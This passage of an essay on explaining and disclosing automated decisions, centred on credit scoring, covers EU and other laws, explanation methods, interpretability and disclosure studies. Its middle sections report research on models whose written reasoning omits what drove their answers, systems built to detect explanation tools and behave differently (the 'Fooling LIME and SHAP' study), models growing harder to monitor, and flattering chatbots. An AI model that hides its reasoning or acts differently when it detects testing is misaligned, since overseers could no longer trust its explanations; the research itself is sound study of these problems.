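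The Act will apply to high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act contained a similar exemption, and postponing the start date gives companies more time to qualify for it. The amendment also clarifies that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company can keep selling new copies of an old system. Public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private credit agency could run an unchanged system indefinitely. SCHUFA's twelve-criteria score, introduced in March 2026, may be too simple to count as an AI system. If it does count, it could stay outside the high-risk rules until SCHUFA redesigns it.

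The amendment also weakened a duty that supports human control. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. A bank will still have to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems once Article 26 applies. Until then, the general duty is its only obligation on staff competence under the AI Act.

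Article 50 took effect as planned on 2 August 2026, but providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The Commission published *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) two weeks before the article took effect.

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from the Austrian Sozialministerium, gave that date before the amendment. Yet the right depends on a decision that uses a high-risk system, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. It could add that the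 exemption for older systems refers to the whole regulation, so those systems are exempt from Article 86 too. An applicant would reply that legislators could have listed Article 86 among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay her right. Both readings are arguable, and a court will probably have to choose between them.

The amendment did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the amendment as one part of a wider package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. Another part would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would specify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That would make it much easier for lenders to rely on the contract exception, because no one could object that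 a loan officer could have made the decision just as well. This part was still a proposal when the AI part became law in July 2026, so the current Article 22 continued to apply.

### Other countries

Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the inherited Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without needing an exception, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The test addresses the right problem, a human who merely passes on a profile,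 but regulators and courts must decide what "meaningful" requires.

Italy moved in the other direction for its public sector. Law 132 of 2025 allows public bodies to use AI only to support officials, who remain responsible for the decision. It also requires these bodies to make the system's operation knowable, a requirement the Consiglio di Stato had already set in 2019. The law reserves legal interpretation and the assessment of evidence for judges. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals must tell people when they use AI. The law gives much less protection to someone a private bank has turned down.

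South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, classifies loan screening as a "high-impact" use. Companies must give advance notice that they use such a system, arrange for people to supervise it, and prepare to explain its results and main criteria as far as is technically feasible. The feasibility condition could excuse companies from explaining the systems that are hardest to understand. Fines reach only 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. Korea's older data protection law may help loan applicants more. Since March 2024 it has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or demand an explanation of it. The right to refuse does not apply if the person consented or if the decision is necessary for a contract, which weakens it for loans.

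In the United States, Colorado passed a broad act on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed its start. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower act, due to take effect in January 2027. The new act drops the general duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination. It still requires notice, an explanation of the system's role after an adverse decision, correction of wrong data, and a way to obtain human review.

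From January 2027, businesses must follow rules on automated decisions written by California's privacy agency, which include the most concrete definition of human involvement in any of these laws. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no reviewer meets all three conditions, the person affected can generally opt out of the automated process, unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The significant decisions covered by the rules include lending, but Californian privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial and credit reporting laws already cover, so many loan applicants will gain little.

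### The refused loan

If OQ applied again in December 2026 and a German bank refused her because of a poor agency score, her best new rights would come from the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which barely mentions AI. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, a lender that rejects an application after consulting a database must name the database and the categories of data it took into account. If the assessment involved automated processing, she can also ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, give her own view and request a review. The processing need not have been fully automated, so she has these rights even if an officer signed the refusal.

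The bank may not know how the agency calculated the score, so she would write to the agency as well. It must send her the data it holds about her, and she can have mistakes corrected, which is sometimes all an applicant needs. If the bank relied heavily on the score, the agency must also explain how it used her data, in terms she can understand. The agency may deny that the bank relied heavily on the score, or claim that the details are trade secrets. She could then complain to the data protection authority or sue, though either could take a long time. The authority or a judge could examine the material that the agency wanted to withhold.

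She probably could not obtain the formula, since the CJEU does not regard a formula as an explanation. Nor could she demand to know how often the score is wrong about people like her. The AI Act may give the bank that information from December 2027, but it won't give it to her. If she thinks a criterion is unfair, as some people in the vzbv report did, these laws help her only if the criterion relies on wrong data or breaks another rule, such as the ban on discrimination.

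If OQ asks, a loan officer must reconsider her case. But the officer may have little information besides the same score, and can refuse her again, since she has no general right to a loan.

She also can't simply decline to be scored. The GDPR lets her object to the agency's use of her data for reasons specific to her situation, but the agency can continue if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh hers. The bank can't waive the assessment either, because the same directive that entitles her to a review requires lenders to assess a consumer's creditworthiness before they lend.

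## What can an explanation of an opaque system tell anyone?

In CK's phone-contract case, the CJEU suggested that an agency might explain a score by saying how much different personal data would have changed it. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The other common technique, feature attribution, divides responsibility for a score among the facts that went into it. Software can produce either kind by feeding the system different data and recording the scores, without anyone reading the system's code or weights.

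### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose a lender uses the following formula and lends to anyone who scores 5 or more:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of euros) − 3 × late payments + years at current address

An applicant earns 40,000 euros, has two late payments on file and has lived at her address for a year. She scores 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, and the lender refuses her.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to her data that would have led to approval. At least three are true:

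- With an income of 50,000 euros, she would have scored 5.
- With one late payment instead of two, she would have scored 6.
- With three years at her address instead of one, she would have scored 5.

Depending on the explanation, the loan applicant might ask for a raise, wait two years, or check whether she really paid late twice. If the lender mentioned only her address, it would be telling the truth, but she might never find out that it had refused her the loan because of a mistaken entry.

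Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for this method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and see what to change, without the company having to disclose its algorithm. They proposed looking for the smallest change that would reverse the result. But the formula doesn't determine whether one late payment is a smaller change than two years at an address, so someone has to decide. They also suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help this applicant more than any single one.

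A counterfactual also assumes that the rest of her data stays the same. If she moves to another city for a job that pays 50,000 euros, her years at the address drop to zero. She then scores 4, and the lender refuses her again.

The usual method of attribution comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised it in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The calculation starts with a comparison case, such as the average applicant, and replaces that person's data with the real applicant's, one fact at a time. It assigns to each fact the change in the score when that fact is replaced. Since that change can depend on which facts were replaced earlier, the method averages it over every possible order. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the difference between the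 applicant's score and the comparison score.

In this lender's formula the order makes no difference, because each fact adds or subtracts points regardless of the others. So each fact's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between her figure and the comparison figure. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000 euros, has one late payment and has lived at the same address for three years, while the average refused applicant earns 30,000 euros, has two late payments and has lived at the same address for one year.

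| Fact | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the average refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 | 2 × (4 − 3) = +2 |
| Late payments | −3 × (2 − 1) = −3 | −3 × (2 − 2) = 0 |
| Years at address | 1 × (1 − 3) = −2 | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Total | −7 (she scores 3, not 10) | +2 (she scores 3, not 1) |

When she is compared with the average applicant, her late payments affect her score more than any other fact. If the comparison is with the average refused applicant instead, they have no effect and only her income matters, which raises her score. Both columns are correct. The right-hand column explains why she did better than a typical person the lender turns down, which is little use for explaining why it refused her. Yet a lender that gave her only those figures could truthfully say that her late payments had contributed nothing.

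The result also depends on whether the lender explains the score or the refusal. The calculation again starts from the average applicant, who scores 10, and replaces that applicant's three facts with the refused woman's, one at a time. After any one or two replacements, the score is still at least 5, so the application is still approved. The third replacement turns approval into refusal, whichever fact it is. Each fact comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the blame. Late payments lowered her score the most, but on this calculation they contributed no more to the refusal than her address did.

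Anyone can check these sums because the formula is short. When a system's criteria affect one another, the method has to consider every combination of them. Twelve criteria give 4,096 combinations, and the 250 in SCHUFA's old score give more than any computer could try. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample, and its designers have to decide what to substitute for the facts they vary. An applicant who receives only the resulting figures can't check any of these choices.

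### Explanations that hide the reason

Practitioners face the same problem with real systems. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods, including LIME, which fits a simple formula to a system's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP. Their datasets included German credit records and the COMPAS data on reoffending. The methods often disagreed about which facts mattered most, and sometimes about whether a fact had helped or hurt. Most of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed had run into such disagreements. The interviewees had no agreed way to resolve them, and some went with the method they preferred.

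The lender's formula shows that two explanations can differ without either being false. But a lender that expects a complaint has a reason to choose the one that makes its decision look best. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this makes such explanations a poor legal safeguard when the company and the person affected have opposing interests. The company controls the system, the explanation method and its settings, and the person usually has no correct answer to compare the explanation with.

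A dishonest company could even build a system that produces misleading explanations, as Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods test a system on large numbers of artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these cases. Their system decided every real loan application by gender alone, but when the detector spotted an artificial case, the system switched to a harmless criterion, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. The explanations therefore often named the harmless criterion and understated the role of gender.

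Slack and colleagues built the system themselves, so their result shows that the deception is possible, but not how common it is. The system still discriminates against real applicants, so a regulator could expose the pattern by comparing how often it actually refuses men and women, even if the lender has manipulated the explanations.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should not need these techniques. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a simplified account of a complex model must sometimes be wrong about it. If the account matched the model in every case, the organisation could use the account instead. If it matches in nine cases out of ten, it misdescribes the tenth, and the person affected can't tell whether her case is the one it gets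 wrong. Rudin therefore wants organisations to use models that people can read from the start, at least for decisions with serious consequences.

The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data that come as meaningful facts in a table, such as age, income or number of convictions. Her main example is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

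- Predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20.
- Predict arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
- Predict arrest for anyone with more than three.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than a hundred pieces of information.

Rudin also gives an example from lending. In 2018 FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, asked contest entrants to build an opaque model that predicted whether homeowners would repay a credit line, and then to explain how the model worked. Rudin's team instead entered a model that people could read directly, and found it about as accurate as the best opaque models they could build.

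These results are strong evidence against assuming that a credit score has to be opaque. They don't guarantee that people will find a good readable model for every problem, and looking for one takes skill and time. A company that sells scores may also prefer a product that competitors can't copy just by reading it. A readable rule can also be unfair. The list above predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. Many people would object to that, and they can because they can read the rule. People have objected to SCHUFA's new score in the same way.

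Rudin's argument is weakest for images and free text, where no short list of rules comes close to a large neural network.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes each word of its output from billions of weights, and nobody can reduce it to a formula like the lender's. Many of these models write out a line of reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If a bank used such a model to assess loan applications, the chain of thought would explain a decision to the applicant only if it were "faithful", meaning that it reflected what actually produced the answer.

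Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints attributed that answer to, for example, a Stanford professor, the model itself in an earlier conversation, or an answer key obtained without permission. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's role.

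In 41,832 runs, the hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and was not reliably higher for larger ones. It also varied widely with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the illicit answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor 53.9 per cent, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5 per cent. A note in a loan file recording that a previous check had rejected the applicant would resemble that last hint, although exam questions differ greatly from lending decisions.

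These percentages depend heavily on the measurement method. Young also used a method that first searched the reasoning for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models, which gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For the professor hint, this method gave 97.3 per cent and the main judge gave 53.9, probably because the method counted any mention of the professor, while the main judge looked for reasoning that depended on him. Young did not check either method against human judgements. The hints were also more explicit than those in earlier research, which may have made models more likely to mention them.

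Using a rough keyword count, Young also found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one OpenAI model the figures were 93 per cent and zero. This matters more to a person awaiting a decision than the previous finding, because an applicant would normally receive only the answer. If a bank deleted the reasoning, it would lose the better record of why it refused her.

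Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests ask for too much. Any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a network, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In three small models, they found that a standard hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then replaced each of these supposedly unfaithful texts with three dots. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to the original answer. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60 per cent.

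Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. If a hint was missing only because the text was short, some of the other attempts ought to mention it. One model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in sixteen attempts, though the other two stayed below 50 per cent. When the hint was hidden in formatting or in labels attached to the question, extra attempts made little difference. By their reasoning, incompleteness is a good explanation for some omissions of the professor hint but a poor one for omissions of the hidden hints.

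Their objection is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning as invention. But it doesn't help the applicant much, because she gets one explanation, not sixteen. If that explanation leaves out the deciding fact in her case, she can't challenge that fact, even if everything she reads is accurate.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem with ordinary, naturally worded questions in which researchers had planted nothing. Some models had a systematic bias towards certain answers and produced arguments for them that left the bias out. Others took plainly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length still had these faults but did better than the rest, which fits the finding of *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that the cues influencing such models appear in their reasoning considerably more often.

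More capable models may need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how much they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better, and some with new designs, solved problems better without written reasoning. Further training by trial and reward, and training on text from other models, could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

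Current models are already becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI has since reported that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement by the Anthropic team that studies the inside of neural networks, includes both the OpenAI and Anthropic results.

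### Looking inside the network

If the written reasoning leaves things out, researchers can try to interpret the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. The most ambitious of these researchers aim to break a network down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce its behaviour. Success would nearly eliminate the technical opacity that Burrell described.

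Two of the leading groups have turned away from this aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team there had long sought to understand networks' mechanisms in full, but this has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about eighteen months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's text doesn't reveal and investigating its causes. Translating internal activity into ordinary language has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

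*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translators, made from two copies of a language model. One copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Training does not directly reward readable or faithful descriptions, yet the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

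During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its text didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods. The descriptions also revealed traits of users, such as gender or occupation, that the model had inferred from context. This would be valuable to a lender, because a model could infer an applicant's gender from a file that doesn't include it. Finding the trait in the activations would not prove that it affected the decision. To prove that, someone would have to change the trait and see whether the decision changed, as with the late payments in the formula.

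Some researchers still try to understand networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argues that earlier researchers misread the evidence about neurons, the basic units of a network. They thought that a network short of space packed unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Their most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

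Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if they are correct, a list of what each neuron responds to falls far short of explaining why a loan was refused. The decision would involve many thousands of neurons, and the applicant would need to know which of them made the difference, compared with which other applicants, and whether they should have.

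### Are people any easier to explain?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argue that this line of criticism holds machines to a higher standard than people. People accept a judge's account of her beliefs, aims and reasons, even though it may be a rationalisation that she sincerely believes. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an automated system should meet the same standard by giving the kind of reasons people give each other, and should not have to expose its inner workings.

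Psychology supports their description of people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when they explained their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. The experiment is very close to a hint test, and the shoppers did worse than any of Young's language models.

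The argument therefore succeeds against anyone who says a system is unacceptable until experts can trace every step inside it. Müller agrees that people don't need full transparency, and he wants explainable AI to help a system's users explain the decisions they base on it. He also notes that the demand for justification rises with the stakes and becomes extremely strict in legal decisions. Equal treatment would then mean holding a system that influences prison sentences to the standard for judges rather than the standard for someone choosing stockings.

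Software is also easier to test than people are, which is a practical reason to ask more of it. A lender can rerun its system on the same application with one fewer late payment, or with a man's details in place of a woman's, and compare the results. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would remember the file. Researchers who suspect employers of discrimination send out matched applications under different names, but this reveals a pattern across many employers and seldom the reason for a single rejection. The opacity of human decisions therefore doesn't excuse a lender from running such tests on its software.

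## Does disclosure change how organisations treat people?

An accurate explanation helps people only if the organisation shares it and they can act on it. Suppose a law required lenders to publish how often their credit scores misjudge people. Applicants would get better decisions only if lenders complied, someone with some power over them read and understood the figures, and the lenders then changed what they did. Researchers have studied compliance and readers' reactions much more than what organisations did afterwards.

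### Do organisations comply?

The best evidence comes from New York City, whose Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and post the results online. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity, or how highly it scores them. Employers must also tell candidates that they use such a tool.

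In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, as a keen job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (2024) by Lucas Wright and colleagues. They may have missed some notices, because employers are allowed to send them directly to applicants and the students didn't apply for any jobs.

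The study can't show whether the roughly 95 per cent of these employers that posted no audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of this, so two companies could use the same software and applicants to only one of them would get an audit. When an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar weakness, because a company can avoid it by claiming that a human plays a real part in the decision.

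The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. They divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios fell below four-fifths, the threshold US agencies use. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

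Such a client may have compared the risks. The city can fine an employer up to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, but publishing a bad ratio could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a bad ratio but doesn't itself prohibit one, so those with the worst ratios have the most to gain from not publishing.

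The city's consumer protection agency did little to check whether companies were disclosing what the law required. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, which called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". The agency waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so compliance may improve.

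Companies that develop large AI models have made many of their disclosures voluntarily, and they can stop. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores these developers out of 100 for publishing facts such as where their training data came from, how they tested for risks and how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

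Part of the fall comes from changes in the assessment. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter and assessed four companies for the first time. But some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but did not do so in 2025.

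The earlier rise suggests that persistent requests can increase disclosure. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports and spent months discussing them with staff, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A year later, several important companies submitted nothing. Five of the largest developers, including Google and OpenAI, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little by reaching the top.

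Even a long disclosure may leave out what a reader needs to interpret it. In 2025 no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models. A high score might therefore mean that a model is capable or that its training data included the questions.

### Do readers use what they are told?

The Cornell students found the search frustrating even though they had training. They clicked through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit, and they often ran out of time. None of the audit reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. Most were tables of rates and ratios, and the law didn't require employers to explain that a lower ratio means a more discriminatory result. Even an applicant who understood the tables wouldn't know whether a human recruiter was more or less biased than the tool, because no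 law makes employers publish that.

Perhaps people would use a disclosure that they couldn't miss or misunderstand. Labels on AI-generated messages are a good test of this, because they are short and appear next to the message. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires some such labels.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, participants read messages about public policies with a label naming an AI author, a label naming a human author, or no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people's views changed, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

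Labelling a chatbot as AI also made little difference to how much it persuaded people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that the user was talking to an AI, together with the EU's label for AI-generated content. Support for the policy the chatbot argued for rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw the label and by 12.6 points among those who didn't. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Afterwards, 97.8 per cent of the people who had seen the label remembered it correctly, so inattention can't explain the result. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence.

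But more specific warnings don't always work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to agree with and flatter its users. A plain AI label did not change any of the perceptions of the system that the researchers measured. Labels that described the flattery lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but had little effect on whether people took its advice.

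Some earlier studies did find that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, especially if the alternative was a human expert. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The findings conflict partly because researchers measured different things. The two newer policy experiments measured opinions, and a person can think less of a source and still change their opinion after reading it.

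Labels can also mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews a study in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated by those images. But the labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated by labelled images, and made them more likely to believe false claims illustrated by human-made images. The review also covers 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People may therefore trust an organisation that discloses its use of AI less than a competitor that uses AI without disclosing it.

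An AI label may still serve its purpose if it doesn't make a message less persuasive, since a good argument is no worse because a machine wrote it, and people may have a right to know its origin anyway. But the label doesn't show readers whether the message is true. Similarly, the notice that a bank will have to give loan applicants under Article 26 of the AI Act won't show them whether the system misjudged them. The experiments used policy messages, which differ greatly from loan decisions, so their results can't predict what applicants will do with the notice.

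Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend that companies first ask who will use a disclosure and for which decisions. Their example is a series of reports in which Anthropic describes how people have misused its models. Governments, security teams and rival developers can use the reports to look for similar threats. These readers have the expertise to understand the reports and jobs that require them to act. The article discusses disclosure recommendations from an organisation that Wallace works for and Allison-Hope consults for, but their question is worth asking of any disclosure law. New York's law, for example, offered job seekers statistical tables that they could do very little with.

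### Why organisations stay opaque on purpose

Cofone and Strandburg analyse deliberate secrecy as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has different interests and knows more about the work. A homeowner, for example, can't easily tell whether a builder has skimped on the foundations. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisation that designs or uses a decision system as its agent.

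Such an organisation can spend too little on making its system accurate, because outsiders rarely see how much better it could have been. It can also concentrate on the mistakes that people notice. Officials can expect blame if they release a defendant who then reoffends, but few people hear about a defendant they detained unnecessarily. Lenders face a similar temptation, because a bank's accounts show unpaid loans but not the refused applicants who would have repaid.

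Disclosure would expose these choices, but the organisation would bear most of the burden, including lawsuits, bad publicity and the expense of improving the system, while other people would get most of the benefit. An organisation that weighs only its own interests will therefore disclose too little, even if nobody in it means any harm. The New York employers who paid for audits and kept them private behaved as this theory predicts.

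Cofone and Strandburg argue that a private bank can be an agent of the public even though it works for its owners, because discrimination and consumer protection laws give private companies public duties when they decide about jobs, housing or credit. They acknowledge that how far those duties should extend is contentious. The argument about incentives applies either way, because even a bank that owes applicants nothing beyond obeying the law has reason to hide evidence that it is breaking it.

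Trade secrecy gives organisations a respectable reason to refuse disclosure. Its main justification is that companies won't invest in new systems if competitors can copy them for free. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this argument doesn't apply when a public agency builds its own system, because taxpayers have already paid for it. The argument is also weak when an agency commissions a custom system, because the developer can include the cost of its research in the price.

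Secrecy about commercial products normally has limits, because competitors may buy a product and take it apart to learn how it works, or invent the same thing independently. They can't easily do this with a credit score. Each person sees only their own score, and the company may be the only one with the data needed to build or check the scoring system. A secret that would last a few years in manufacturing could therefore last indefinitely in lending. An organisation can also choose an opaque model where a readable one would do nearly as well, and then blame the technology for not explaining its decisions.

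Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, if the error profile showed large differences between groups, or many more mistakes of one kind than another, the law would presume that the organisation had to disclose further details, and the organisation would have to argue against this. A regulator could apply the rule without first proving discrimination, but it would have to be better at spotting problems than New York's agency was. Cofone and Strandburg assume for the sake of argument that disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability, and they acknowledge that achieving this is a difficult problem of its own.

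### Seeing a system without being able to govern it

In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that people often mistake seeing inside a system for understanding and governing it. Disclosure loses its purpose if those who see a problem have no power to change anything, and repeated exposure of wrongdoing that goes unpunished can make people cynical. An organisation can also hide something important by publishing so much that nobody can find it.

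New York's job seekers had very little power. They could ask for an alternative to the automated tool, but the employer didn't have to offer one unless another law required it, for instance because the job seeker had a disability. Local Law 144 gave them no right to sue. Someone who found an audit, understood it and disliked the result could complain to the city or not apply for the job.

Ananny and Crawford wanted people to examine the organisations, staff and rules that determine what the software does, as well as the software itself. In New York, this would mean asking how much weight recruiters give a score and who can make them stop using it, neither of which can be learned from the code.

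In 2022 the philosopher Hao Wang argued that transparency can itself be a form of manipulation. His example was the American FICO credit score, whose main criteria are public. Once people know that paying bills on time raises their score, they try to become the kind of borrower who scores well, and lenders benefit from having more disciplined customers. People may also come to see the criteria as natural and objective, and stop asking whether the score is fair.

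In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) agrees with Wang that transparency can manipulate people but disagrees about why. Wang held that it exploits people's vulnerabilities. Klenk answers that following norms is an ordinary human trait, and that an unfair score was already unfair before anyone described it. For Klenk, influence is manipulative when someone chooses a method for its effect on people rather than to show them their reasons for acting or believing something. On this view, a company that explains its algorithm in a video is manipulating people if it chose the video to win their favour, even if every word is true, but not if it chose the video because videos help people learn.

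Klenk's definition of manipulation identifies a real danger, since a lender could send every refused applicant a friendly, accurate explanation meant to discourage complaints. But the definition depends on motives, which applicants and regulators can seldom observe. It also fits awkwardly with disclosure laws, which exist to make companies publish things they would rather not. On Klenk's strict reading, a company that chose its method of disclosure only to satisfy a regulator would be manipulating people even if the disclosure happened to help them. A regulator would do better to test whether people can use an explanation to make a decision or find an error.

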